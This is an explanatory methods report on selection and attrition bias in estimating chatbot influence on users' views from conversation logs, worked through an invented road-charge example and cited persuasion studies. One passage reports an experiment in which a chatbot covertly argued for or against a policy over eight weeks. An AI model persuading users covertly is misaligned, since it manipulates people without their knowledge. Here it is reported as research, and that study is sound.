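# Selection and attrition bias when estimating AI influence from conversation logs

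## What a conversation log shows about influence, and what it leaves out

A conversation log is the stored record of what people typed to an AI chatbot and what the chatbot wrote back. AI companies keep millions of these logs, research groups publish some of them, and both have started using them to study whether chatbots change what people believe or want. The results are subject to two biases. Selection bias arises because people who bring up a topic with a chatbot are not typical of its users. Attrition bias arises because many people stop writing before they have typed anything that would reveal a change of mind. Survey researchers and epidemiologists have dealt with both biases for decades, but they could often ask people for their views at the start, which researchers working only from logs cannot do.

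In an invented but ordinary case, a woman asks a chatbot about her city's plan to charge drivers for entering the centre, suggesting that it's unfair to people who can't afford it. The chatbot replies in four paragraphs, explaining how such charges work, mentioning discounts for drivers on low incomes, and mildly supporting the charge. Six minutes later she writes that discounts would make it less bad, and asks which cities have them. The chatbot lists a few and she never writes again. A second user opens with almost the same question, gets almost the same reply, and closes the window.

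The log holds the woman's two messages, the two replies, the times, the name of the model and perhaps a rough location. For the second user, it holds one message and one reply. Public logs contain about this much or less. WildChat is a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish what they typed. The service handled each turn separately, so the researchers joined turns into conversations by matching the earlier text, the IP address and the browser's request headers (*WildChat*, 2024). The published version includes a scrambled IP address, a country and a state.

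Whether two conversations come from the same person is therefore partly a guess. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used a later version of the collection and first removed 3,099 scrambled addresses that looked like shared networks, along with their 677,000 conversations. They still considered the remaining addresses far less reliable for identifying individuals than the logins and cookies they had for users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a site where people try out and compare models, has no user identifier.

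The log leaves out much more, including what the woman thought of the charge before she typed, what she thought the next day, and what she would have thought had she never asked. Her opening question is a poor guide to her earlier view, for reasons that need separate discussion. For the second user, even the immediate reaction is missing.

In most conversations, nobody expresses a position. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.30 million public conversations and found political content in 3.9% of them. Most users in those conversations wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and only a small minority stated an opinion. Zu warns against treating such logs as ready-made data on attitudes.

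*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for cases where it distorted users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Transcripts mostly don't show users' values and actions, so the researchers mainly rated the *potential* for distortion. They counted an actual distortion only when the user's own words showed it, for instance when the user expressed regret or described acting on a false belief. By that standard, they found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. They acknowledge that both figures are probably too low, because the logs don't capture the regret of someone who follows advice and never comes back.

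### Influence as a contrast

In this report, influence means the difference between a user's belief or preference after an AI interaction and what it would have been without that interaction, or with a different AI reply. Statisticians write this with potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be the woman's support for the road charge a week later if she has the conversation, and Y(0) her support a week later if she does not. The influence on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Because she either has the conversation or doesn't, one of the two numbers is always missing, and more logging cannot recover it.

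Researchers can hope to estimate an average over a group, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the mean. In their glossary, *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) say a study must state which average it is estimating, because averages for different groups can differ a lot in size and in how easily a study can get them wrong. The exact quantity a study aims to estimate is called its estimand. For AI influence, the estimand has to specify whose views are measured, which AI behaviour is compared with what, and over what period.

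Under this definition, influence depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the woman would have read about the discounts in the local paper that evening, the chatbot may have had almost no influence on her by the end of the week, even though she visibly changed her mind during the chat. And if her friends would have made her more opposed to the charge, a conversation that left her view unchanged did influence her.

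### The usual measure

Analysts can't compute Y(1) − Y(0) from a log, so they tend to compute the change in expressed stance between a user's first and last messages. Expressed stance is the position on a topic that a reader or classifier (now usually another language model) infers from what the user wrote.

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 people and had most of them debate a controversial question with a chatbot that took the opposite side. They split each conversation into overlapping pairs of consecutive user messages, keeping the chatbot's reply between them. They gave a language model, GPT-4.1, all of a user's pairs and the question under debate, and had it label each pair "agree", "disagree" or "same", depending on whether the second message had moved towards the proposition, away from it, or neither. Its labels matched human labels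 on 90.3% of the pairs in a sample of 25 conversations.

That accuracy is decent, but the classifier had information that a deployed log lacks. Each participant wrote an opinion on the question before the debate and another afterwards, and the team treated these texts as the first and last messages. A debate with N user messages therefore yielded N + 1 pairs. In an ordinary log, the same debate would yield N − 1, and the second user in the road-charge case, who wrote once, yields none. Participants also had to send at least five messages and stay for ten minutes, which real users need not do. The labels give the direction of a change but not its size, so measuring influence in points requires a different classifier that places each message on a scale.

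A bigger difficulty would remain even if every label were right. A change between the first and last message equals influence only if the user's view would otherwise have stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues checked this with a control group, who read one AI-written statement against their opinion and could search the web, but had no dialogue. On a five-point scale, ignoring direction, the control group's opinions moved by 0.747 on average, compared with 0.869 for those who debated the standard chatbot and 0.927 for those whose chatbot had personal information about them.

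An analyst with only the standard chatbot group's data would have credited the chatbot with the whole 0.869. Comparison with the control group leaves 0.122, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 0.122 isn't a reliable measure of the chatbot's total influence either, for two reasons. The control group had also read an AI's argument, so the contrast captures only what dialogue adds to reading. And absolute changes count movement in any direction, so people who simply tick a neighbouring box the second time push up all three figures. Still, most of the movement in the chatbot groups also appeared in the control group, which had no dialogue.

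### Which effect, of what

"The effect of the conversation" can mean several things, and what a dataset could show depends on which one is meant. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) separates these meanings. Its central term is the conversational policy, the rule by which a chatbot turns the conversation so far into its next reply, including its hidden instructions, its training and the randomness in its output. The table gives five of the paper's estimands, with Y as the user's later view of the road charge.

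| Estimand | Contrast | Question about the road charge |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment effect | E[Y(z) − Y(z′)] | How would later views differ if a researcher put users in condition z instead of z′, whatever they then did there? |
| Policy effect | E[Y(π) − Y(π′)] | How would they differ if the company ran a chatbot with reply rule π instead of π′? |
| Conversation effect | E[Y(c) − Y(c′)] | How would they differ if users went through this exact exchange instead of that one? |
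| Feature effect | E[Y(d) − Y(d′)] | How would they differ if the exchange had more of some property, say one-sidedness? |
| Dose effect | E[Y(e) − Y(e′)] | How would they differ if users met that property over more turns? |

People who study logs usually want to estimate one of the last three effects, because they want to know how the one-sided arguments in some transcripts influenced users. These effects are also the hardest to estimate, because the user writes half of the transcript.

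Fresh and Shin illustrate this with an experiment on civility. A researcher randomly assigns people to a polite or a rude chatbot and afterwards asks what they think of democratic institutions. Two people are assigned to the rude chatbot, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll. The chatbot opens the same way with both. The therapist calms the exchange within a few messages and has a fairly civil conversation. The troll answers with an insult, and the conversation grows more hostile. They have quite different conversations in the same condition because of who they are, and who they are probably also affects what they think of democratic institutions.

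A user's traits shape their first message, the chatbot generates its reply from the conversation so far, and that reply shapes the user's next message. The same traits also directly affect the user's views after the conversation. Comparing people whose conversations turned nasty with people whose conversations stayed civil therefore mixes the effect of nastiness with existing differences between the two groups. Randomly assigning people to chatbots does not solve this, because users still influence how their conversations go. The comparison isolates the effect of the conversation only if the conversation a person ends up having is unrelated to how that person would respond to any of the possible conversations. This is hard to believe, because the user's traits can affect both.

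Another problem is that a reply's features tend to occur together. A one-sided reply about road charges is likely to be more confident, and perhaps shorter, so the transcript can't show how much each feature influenced the user. Dose has all these problems too, and it also depends on how long the user stays.

Random assignment identifies the first two effects in the table. If a company runs two versions of its chatbot on randomly chosen users, the difference in average later views is the policy effect, as long as each version stays the same from user to user and doesn't learn from earlier conversations. But measuring that difference requires the later views of everyone in both groups. A log contains a later view only for users who raised the topic and kept writing, so even a perfectly randomised test compares selected people if the outcome comes from the transcripts.

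Most logs involve no assignment to conditions, and the user writes first, so even the opening reply depends on the user. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, partly addresses this by using the randomness in a chatbot's output, since the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Among users with closely matched first messages, who gets a refusal is close to random, so comparing the two groups estimates the refusal's effect. This holds only if the matching accounts for everything in the wording that affects both whether the model refuses and what the user does next. The design works because Kireyev's outcome is whether the user writes again, which the log records for every conversation. A study of beliefs could use the same randomness but would still have no outcome for the people who left.

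### Whose influence

The averages so far have not specified which people they cover. They could cover at least three groups: all users of the chatbot, topic raisers (users who bring up the topic in at least one logged conversation) and continuers (users who write again after an AI reply, so that a later stance can be read). A regulator worried about public opinion probably wants the average for all users, or for an even wider population, but the average for continuers is the easiest to estimate from a log. None of these groups is wrong in itself, but it is a mistake to report an average for continuers as an average for all users.

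To make the difference easy to compute, the rest of this discussion uses an invented population of 10,000 chatbot users. Of these, 8,000 are uncommitted, meaning they have no firm view on the road charge. Discussing it with the chatbot would shift each of them 8 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, towards the position its replies favour. The other 2,000 are engaged, meaning they follow the issue and have mostly made up their minds, and each would shift 2 points. Without the discussion nobody's view would move, so these shifts are influence in the full sense, Y(1) − Y(0).

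Attitude scales of this sort are common in persuasion research. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,500 people rated policy stances on 0–100 sliders before and after the treatment, and the average rose from 50.06 to 60.73. This before-and-after change has the weakness already described, but it suggests that a shift of 8 points is plausible.

If all 10,000 users discussed the charge, the average influence would be

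(8,000 × 8 + 2,000 × 2) / 10,000 = 6.8 points.

When the question concerns all users, the target is the overall average of 6.8. A smaller group's average depends only on its mix of uncommitted and engaged users. If a share p of the group is uncommitted, the average is 8p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 6p. Setting p = 0.8 gives the overall 6.8. A group in which half the users are engaged averages 5, and one with only engaged users averages 2. Each of these averages is correct for its group.

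Assume for now that whenever a user's later stance appears in the log, the analyst can measure the shift without error and gets the true 8 or the true 2. Real logs are far less accurate, but this assumption isolates the problem of who is in the data.

### Other sources of error

Confounding is a separate problem that needs its own remedy. It occurs when something affects both what the AI writes and what the user later thinks. Suppose a man who has just sold his car asks a chatbot about a road charge in a way that draws a favourable reply. Over the following week, he warms to the charge because he no longer drives. Comparing him with drivers who got sceptical replies would wrongly attribute his change of view to the chatbot instead of the sale of his car.

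Selection bias can occur without confounding. A company might toss a coin to decide whether each user gets a blunt or a gentle reply. If the blunt reply irritates half its readers into leaving and wins over the rest, bluntness will look persuasive among the users who continue, even though the coin toss was fair. *A counterfactual approach to bias and effect modification* makes the general point that selection can break the comparison even when the exposure is random. Analysts often introduce this bias themselves by dropping records that lack an outcome. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* notes that the resulting estimate can be wrong both for the general population and for the selected people themselves. In the coin-toss example, it is wrong even for the users who continue, because different kinds of users stay after a blunt reply than after a gentle one.

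A classifier can mislabel messages no matter who wrote them. Even at 90% accuracy, it can find more false changes of mind than real ones if people rarely change their minds. Suppose they do so in 5 of every 100 message pairs, and the classifier mislabels a tenth of the other 95. It then counts nine or ten false changes and at most five real ones. If the false changes are split evenly between the two directions, they cancel out in an average shift. But people are polite to chatbots that have just argued for something, so a classifier that reads "fair point, thanks" as agreement will skew the average toward the chatbot's position.

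Regression to the mean can also look like influence. An unusually extreme measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose someone whose support for the charge is usually around 40 gets a parking fine and opens the chatbot while angry. His first messages suggest support of 25, but an hour later his messages suggest 40 again. An analyst who selects the most hostile opening messages will include many such people and find an average shift towards the charge, whatever the chatbot wrote.

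In the invented population, nobody has a bad day, views are measured perfectly, and they change only when the chatbot changes them. So if an analyst averages the shifts in the log and gets 5 instead of 6.8, the whole difference comes from which people are in the average.

### Three kinds of missing outcome

How much an analyst can do about such a gap depends on why the other outcomes are missing. Statisticians distinguish three situations, whose names are easy to confuse.

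Outcomes are *missing completely at random* if the chance of being missing does not depend on any characteristic of the person, recorded or unrecorded. For example, a disk fault might wipe every tenth conversation. Apart from chance differences, the surviving conversations have the same mix of users as before, so the average stays at 6.8 and the analyst loses only precision.

Outcomes are *missing at random* if, among people with the same recorded features, those with missing outcomes do not differ systematically from the rest. Despite the name, outcomes can be missing much more often in some groups than in others. Suppose engaged users keep writing far more often than uncommitted users, so that half of the readable shifts come from engaged users and the raw average is 5. Suppose also that the company's records mark each user as engaged or uncommitted, and that within each type, users whose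 shifts are readable are just like those whose shifts are not. The analyst can then take the average of 8 among the uncommitted and the average of 2 among the engaged, weight them by the 8,000 uncommitted and 2,000 engaged users, and recover the true average of 6.8.

Outcomes are *missing not at random* if the missing ones still differ from the recorded ones after the analyst accounts for everything on record. The obvious case is a user who leaves because the reply did not change her view, so the lack of change is the reason her outcome is missing.

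A less obvious case arises if the lopsided example keeps the same users, shifts and departures, but the log no longer records who is engaged. Users with small shifts are overrepresented and nothing in the log explains why, so outcomes that were missing at random are now missing not at random, even though no one behaved differently. The analyst sees a set of 8s and a set of 2s, averaging 5, and cannot tell from them that the uncommitted make up four fifths of the users but only half of the readable outcomes. The analyst would need evidence from the conversations that ended early or never took place.

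## How people who raise a topic differ from everyone else

Most people who use a chatbot will never mention a road charge to it. Those who mention it have some reason, such as driving into the centre every day, campaigning on the issue, or having just heard that the charge starts on Monday. *Topic selection* is the process by which some users and not others come to raise a topic. It can bias an estimate of influence in two ways. Topic raisers may respond to the chatbot differently from other users, in which case their average shift differs from the average across all users. The chatbot's earlier replies may also affect who raises the topic, which can bias even a comparison among topic raisers.

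In the invented population, suppose that 1% of the uncommitted users and 20% of the engaged users raise the road charge at some point. That makes 80 uncommitted and 400 engaged topic raisers, 480 in all, and their average shift is

(80 × 8 + 400 × 2) / 480 = 3.0 points.

That is correct for the 480, but less than half the 6.8 points that all 10,000 users would average if they discussed the charge.

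There is a simple formula for the size of this error. Write r for a user's chance of raising the topic and s for the shift that discussing it would produce. Then

average shift of topic raisers − average shift of all users = Cov(r, s) / E[r],

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. In the example the covariance is −0.1824 and the average chance of raising the topic is 0.048, which gives −3.8, the distance from 6.8 down to 3.0. So if the chance of raising a topic has nothing to do with how people respond, there is no error, however few people raise it. Rarity alone does no harm to the average. With rates of 0.1% and 2%, topic raisers would still average 3.0, although there would be only 48 of them.

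Selection can also make the estimate too high. If 20% of the uncommitted and 1% of the engaged raised the charge, topic raisers would average 7.9, which is too high by 1.1. Selection can't raise the estimate much more than that in this population, because most users are uncommitted and nobody shifts by more than 8, but it can lower the estimate by much more.

### When earlier replies affect who asks

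The other problem is easiest to see in a causal graph, where boxes are things that vary and arrows are causes. The first box is what the chatbot wrote in an earlier conversation, such as whether it mentioned the road charge while answering a question about parking. The second is how settled the user's view of the charge is. Both have arrows to a third box, whether the user later raises the charge. The second box also has an arrow to a fourth, how far the discussion shifts the user's view. There is no arrow from the earlier mention to the shift because, in this example, the mention doesn't make anyone easier or harder to persuade.

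Statisticians call the third box a *collider*, because two arrows run into it. The earlier mention and how settled people's views are have no relationship among all users, but they are related among users who raise the topic. Someone who brings up the charge without prompting probably cared about it already, while someone who brings it up after the chatbot mentioned it could be almost anyone. *Collider bias* is the false association that appears when an analyst keeps only the cases with a particular value of a collider, here the users who raised the topic.

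Suppose the company tosses a coin for each user, so that half of each type get the earlier mention. Engaged users raise the charge 20% of the time with or without the mention. Uncommitted users raise it 1.8% of the time with the mention and 0.2% of the time without it, so their overall rate stays at 1%.

| Earlier reply | Uncommitted topic raisers | Engaged topic raisers | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
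| Mentioned the charge | 72 | 200 | 3.6 |
| Did not mention it | 8 | 200 | 2.2 |

An earlier mention doesn't change anybody's shift, but an analyst comparing the two rows would conclude that it makes the later conversation 1.4 points more persuasive. The coin toss doesn't prevent this error, just as it didn't with the blunt and gentle replies. Unlike the 3.0, which was right for topic raisers, the 1.4 isn't right for any group. The 1.4-point difference would vanish only if the mention multiplied both types' rates by the same factor, which would keep the mix of people the same in both rows.

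What a chatbot writes affects which topics come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had a chatbot covertly argue for or against a universal basic income. The policy came up at least once with 65% of users whose chatbot was meant to argue for it and 56% of those whose chatbot was meant to argue against it, apparently because favourable arguments were easier to work into the conversation. If an analysis included only the users with whom the policy came up, it would compare two groups that had been filtered differently.

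Analysts of experiments run the same risk whenever they group people by something they did after the treatment began. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment in which 477 people got false health information from a chatbot that was either very conversational or less so. Some of them could click a button to check the answer, and trust fell only among those who clicked. Checking may have made them more sceptical, but people who already had doubts were probably also more likely to click. The chattier replies may also have discouraged some people from clicking, so those who clicked aren't a fair sample of either group.

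### Which way the error runs

Logs could plausibly understate influence on political views, as they do in the invented population, or overstate it.

The argument that conversation logs understate AI influence needs three premises: people who bring up politics follow it more closely than other users, people who follow politics closely hold firmer views, and firmer views change less.

Some indirect evidence about who asks chatbots political questions comes from research on voting advice applications, the online questionnaires that match voters to parties. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), which tests chatbots as voting advisers on German survey data, cites a 2014 finding that these applications tend to benefit people who already have a strong interest in politics. But looking for such a questionnaire takes more interest than typing a question into a chatbot that is already open.

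How much topic raisers differ from everyone else also depends on how the analyst defines the topic. Zu's definition of political content includes drafting a complaint to a public agency and asking how a benefit works, which people mostly do because they have a problem to solve. If an analyst counts everyone who asks how to pay the road charge, the topic raisers will be drivers with all sorts of views, but they will look far more like the engaged 2,000 if the analyst counts only people who argue about whether the charge is fair.

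The same definition can pick out different people from one week to the next. Zu found that after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, Americans didn't talk politics with chatbots much more often. However, their political conversations became more likely to contain an opinion, and the opinions became more extreme. Conversations elsewhere showed no comparable change. A log from that week would therefore contain more stances, from people with stronger views.

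*Persuading the Enemy* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues, 2019) recounts the political scientist John Zaller's argument that people who are moderately aware of politics are the easiest to persuade. They pay enough attention to hear political messages but not enough to argue back well. The least aware are usually hard to persuade because they miss these messages, but that doesn't protect them in a chatbot conversation, where everyone hears the message. The most engaged can still argue back, so on Zaller's account they should remain the hardest to persuade.

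Velez and colleagues found only weak evidence that firm views move less. A single openly persuasive conversation had, if anything, a smaller effect on people whose views were further from the middle of the scale, but this result depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. Covert argument over several weeks moved people with strong and weak views about equally. Distance from the middle is also an imperfect measure of firmness, since someone can hold a moderate view stubbornly.

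The weakness of that result matters because the error from topic selection is proportional to the difference in response between engaged users and everyone else. If engaged users shifted by 6 points instead of 2, and people raised the charge at the same rates, topic raisers would average 6.3 and all users 7.6. The gap would be 1.3 points instead of 3.8. In the invented population, engaged people are much harder to move than others, but the evidence doesn't establish that this is true of real users.

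Conversation logs may overstate AI influence if people raise a topic because they are undecided, upset or have nobody else to ask, and if such people are easier to influence. Surveys can help show who asks because they also reach people who don't, including those who use no chatbot at all. Only 49% of American adults had ever used a chatbot, according to a Pew Research Center report described in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026).

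Surveys partly fit the idea that people who ask chatbots about health have nobody else to ask. Salud America!'s *Chatbot Diagnosis* summarises Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which about one in four said they use chatbots to diagnose symptoms. The reasons for asking included low cost and discomfort about raising a subject with someone. Younger adults were among the most likely to ask, according to Pew Research Center's *Asian Americans and younger adults are among the most likely*. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past month, 27% said they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they couldn't. But more than half of respondents said they used AI to supplement their care, before or after seeing a doctor.

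How long a chatbot's influence lasts depends partly on whether the person also sees a doctor. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer and a doctor corrects it two days later, little influence remains by the end of the week, but someone who can't afford the doctor may go on believing it. That would make influence larger among some of the people who ask, but none of these surveys measured how much a chatbot influenced anyone. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that nearly all chatbot health users find the information helpful, though people who expected it to be useless presumably didn't ask.

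Some people ask because they want to hear that they are right, and they could bias the estimate in either direction. If the chatbot agrees with them, their views may have little room to shift, or may become more extreme. Research on news shows how strong the preference for agreement can be. When de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues offered a free choice of articles, 61% of Republicans picked the one from the conservative network Fox News and 12% the one from the liberal network MSNBC. Among Democrats, 24% picked Fox and 45% MSNBC. Chatbots carry no such labels, but a user can get a similar result by wording the question to invite agreement.

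### Choosing an AI and being given one

The evidence is better on personal matters, because one team recorded people's preferences and then assigned them to conditions at random. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, recruited 1,951 people for three studies. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI, depending on the study.

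People who would take a personal matter to an AI already differ from others, at least in what they believe about AI. On seven-point scales, those who chose the AI rated it 1.9 points less judgmental than a human on average. Those who chose a human saw almost no difference in how judgmental the two would be, but expected a human to be 2.2 points more supportive.

The first study stopped there. In the other two, the researchers randomly assigned people to a human or AI partner regardless of their choice, told them which they had, and gave them five minutes to talk by text. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The human partners were other participants, given the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

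Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it were 1.22 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale than those who got a human. They also enjoyed the conversation more, felt more empathy from their partner and were more eager to continue. Among people who had chosen a human, those who got the AI were 0.52 points more satisfied, but this difference was significant only when the researchers pooled the two studies. The AI had no significant advantage in empathy, enjoyment or wish to continue for this group. An AI model rated the AI partners' replies as equally empathetic whether or not the user had chosen an AI, so the difference seems to lie in how people perceived the replies.

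An ordinary chatbot log mostly contains people who chose an AI and got one, the group with the highest ratings. Weighting the two satisfaction advantages by group size (616 participants chose the AI and 328 chose a human) gives an average of about 0.98 points across all participants. The figure for those who chose the AI, 1.22, is about a quarter too high. Selection therefore leads to an overestimate here, whereas in the road-charge example it leads to an underestimate.

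The researchers also asked whom people would want to talk to next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect was similar in direction and size whether people had originally wanted an AI or a human.

The 70.1% is only a slight rise, though, since by the participant counts in the paper, 67.7% of the people assigned to the AI had chosen it beforehand. Among those assigned to a human, the share choosing the AI fell from 62.2% to 45.5%, so most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and then wanted to do so again. The experiment had no group that talked to nobody, so it can't show how much the AI conversation by itself changed people's choices. Assignment also wasn't perfectly random, because people who waited more than three minutes for a human partner got the AI instead.

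A fourth study, done with OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked with ChatGPT. They talked to it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. At the start and the end, participants said who they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could name both an AI and a human.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, day 1 to day 28 | Would choose a human, day 1 to day 28 |
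|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

The non-personal group also used ChatGPT daily for a month, and their preferences hardly changed, so the shift in the personal group isn't just a result of growing used to the chatbot. In a log, by contrast, the people who discuss personal matters would mostly be those who already liked doing so.

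One weakness is that the groups differed on the first day by more than random assignment would usually produce in groups of similar size. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 remained, so uneven dropout may be the reason. After adjusting for initial preference, the researchers still found that the odds of choosing AI at the end were three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group.

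Shi and colleagues also found that participants who shared more of their problems with ChatGPT ended up more inclined to choose an AI than others with the same initial preference and assigned topic. But participants decided for themselves how much to share, and those who shared more may already have been growing to like the chatbot for other reasons. In ordinary logs, people also choose the topic, so comparisons between topics have the same problem.

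Selection therefore affects some findings differently from others. Looking only at people who chose an AI exaggerates how much better people in general would rate its support, but it still shows the correct direction of the effect on later preference, which was the same in both groups. Whether a log's unusual users make a particular finding wrong depends on whether they respond differently from other people on the outcome being measured.

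### Experiments that record the choice first

Political scientists developed designs like this to study partisan television, where viewers also select themselves. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues describe two that Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson used. In the first, they assigned half of their participants a liberal, conservative or entertainment programme and let the other half choose among the same three. Comparing the halves shows how much the freedom to choose changes the overall effect, but with three programmes it can't isolate the effect on people who would choose a particular one. In the second, they asked all participants what they would choose and then assigned programmes at random. This gives the effect on people with each preference, provided they would really choose what they say they would. The support experiments by Shi and colleagues use this second design.

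Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, combined the two. Everyone first states a preference. After some unrelated questions, the researchers randomly put each person in a forced group, which gets a random treatment, or a free group, which gets whatever it picks. They then measure the outcome for everyone. The estimand is the average choice-specific treatment effect,

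τ(a, a′ | c) = E[Y(a) − Y(a′) | C = c],

which is the effect of treatment a instead of a′ on people who would choose c if left to themselves. Averaging these effects, weighted by how many people would make each choice, gives the effect on everyone.

With only two options, the researchers don't even need to ask about preferences. Suppose a company could take three random samples from the invented population, make one discuss the road charge, keep one off the subject and leave one free. Compared with the sample kept off the subject, the sample made to discuss it would end up 6.8 points higher. In the free sample, 4.8% would raise the charge and shift by 3.0 points on average, so the whole sample would end up 0.144 points higher. Then

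- the effect on people who would raise the charge is 0.144 / 0.048 = 3.0 points;
- the effect on people who would not is (6.8 − 0.144) / 0.952 = 7.0 points.

The company would have both numbers without identifying any engaged users, but in practice the experiment would have to be enormous. If later views had a standard deviation of 25 points, reliably detecting a difference of 0.144 points would take about 470,000 people in each of the two samples being compared. Researchers can use smaller samples if they ask people in advance whether they would raise the topic, then recruit more of those who say yes.

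With three or more options, the group that chooses freely no longer provides enough information on its own, so researchers have to rely partly on what people say they would choose, which is risky. Knox and colleagues tested their design on 3,023 Americans, using clips from partisan news and entertainment shows. When free to choose, 83% of those who said they would watch news from their own side did so, compared with 78% for news from the other side and 91% for entertainment. The people who switched also reacted differently. Among viewers who freely picked news from their own side, those who had said they would do so rated it 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those who had said they would watch entertainment rated it 0.60.

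In the same experiment, people's reactions to a clip depended on which news they preferred. In the forced group, people who preferred their own side's news rated the other side's clip 0.26 lower than others with the same preference rated entertainment. The difference was only 0.09 among people who had said they would choose the other side's news. An analyst who saw only these willing viewers would have missed most of the hostility to the other side's clip.

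De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues used the design to measure persuasion in 7,298 people, with articles about legalising marijuana. In the free group, people who preferred and read the Fox article were 0.16 more conservative, on a scale from 0 to 1, than people who preferred and read the MSNBC article. Most of that difference came from who chose which article, though an analyst with only those readers' answers might have attributed all of it to the articles. In the forced group, reading Fox instead of MSNBC moved people by 0.04 if they preferred entertainment, by 0.035 if they preferred Fox, and by a statistically insignificant 0.018 if they preferred MSNBC.

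These effects are fragile. Between 16% and 19% of the free group didn't choose what they had said they would. Allowing the average opinions of people who state a preference and people who act on it to differ by as little as 0.01 would make the effect on those who preferred entertainment statistically indistinguishable from zero. The figures only slightly support the idea that people who seek out politics are harder to persuade, since Fox readers moved almost as much as people who would rather have read about food.

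A conversation log resembles the free group with most of its data missing, because it contains the people who chose to discuss the road charge but no later views from those who chose not to. It also has no forced group, in which people who would never have mentioned the charge had to discuss it and people who would have mentioned it could not. An analyst cannot weight or model the 480 topic raisers to estimate how the other 9,520 users would have responded without assuming that some of the 480 resemble them. A company could create the missing groups by asking users for their preferences, assigning topics at random and surveying everyone afterwards, but it would still have to assume that a conversation someone was pushed into has the same effect as one they sought out.

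## Influence per conversation and influence per user

The road-charge example gives three different averages. Users who raise the charge shift by an average of 3.0 points. If all 10,000 users discussed it, they would shift by an average of 6.8 points. The average shift across all 10,000 as they actually behave is 0.144 points, because only 4.8% of them raise it.

A city official who wants to know whether the chatbot has moved public opinion needs the 0.144. Someone worried about the people who go to a chatbot for advice needs the 3.0. The 6.8 would matter if the company started bringing up the charge with everyone, and researchers would get the same figure by telling a random sample of users to discuss it. Multiplying that experimental result by the 4.8% of users who raise the topic gives 0.33, more than double the true figure of 0.144, because the people who raise the charge are harder to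 persuade than the people in the experiment.

Averaging over conversations gives yet another figure. Suppose each of the 80 uncommitted topic raisers discusses the charge once, while each of the 400 engaged ones discusses it three times and still shifts by only 2 points in total. The average shift across the 1,280 conversations is then 1.1 points, although the average per topic raiser is still 3.0.

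Companies usually publish the share of conversations about a topic, which can be smaller than the share of users who discuss it. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. If every conversation had an independent 0.51% chance of being about elections, a user with 100 conversations would have a 40% chance of having at least one about them. The real share of users is probably lower, since the same people often return to politics, but it could still be far above 0.51%.

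### Receiving a message and accepting it

Zaller split persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI persuasion had mostly measured acceptance. In a typical survey experiment, researchers choose an issue and pay people to talk to a chatbot about it, so everyone receives the message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 people in total. Participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but the persuasive conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

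Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms to see how many people would talk to a chatbot about politics outside a survey. One advertisement offered a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (under 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. In one of the team's survey experiments, support for a policy was about 5 percentage points higher a month after a chatbot conversation than it would have been without one. If the conversations had the same effect on these 73 people, they would win over three or four of them. Averaged over everyone who saw the advertisement, the effect would be about 0.04 percentage points.

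The same team estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 per voter persuaded by chatbot and $100 per voter persuaded by YouTube advertisements. The comparison is weak because, to allow for the difference between a survey and real life, they cut the advertisements' effect to 1% of what their experiment had found but left the chatbot's effect at 100%. The 1% was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted, and with the median guess of 14%, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The low rate of uptake is a more solid finding, though it comes from a couple of small advertising campaigns.

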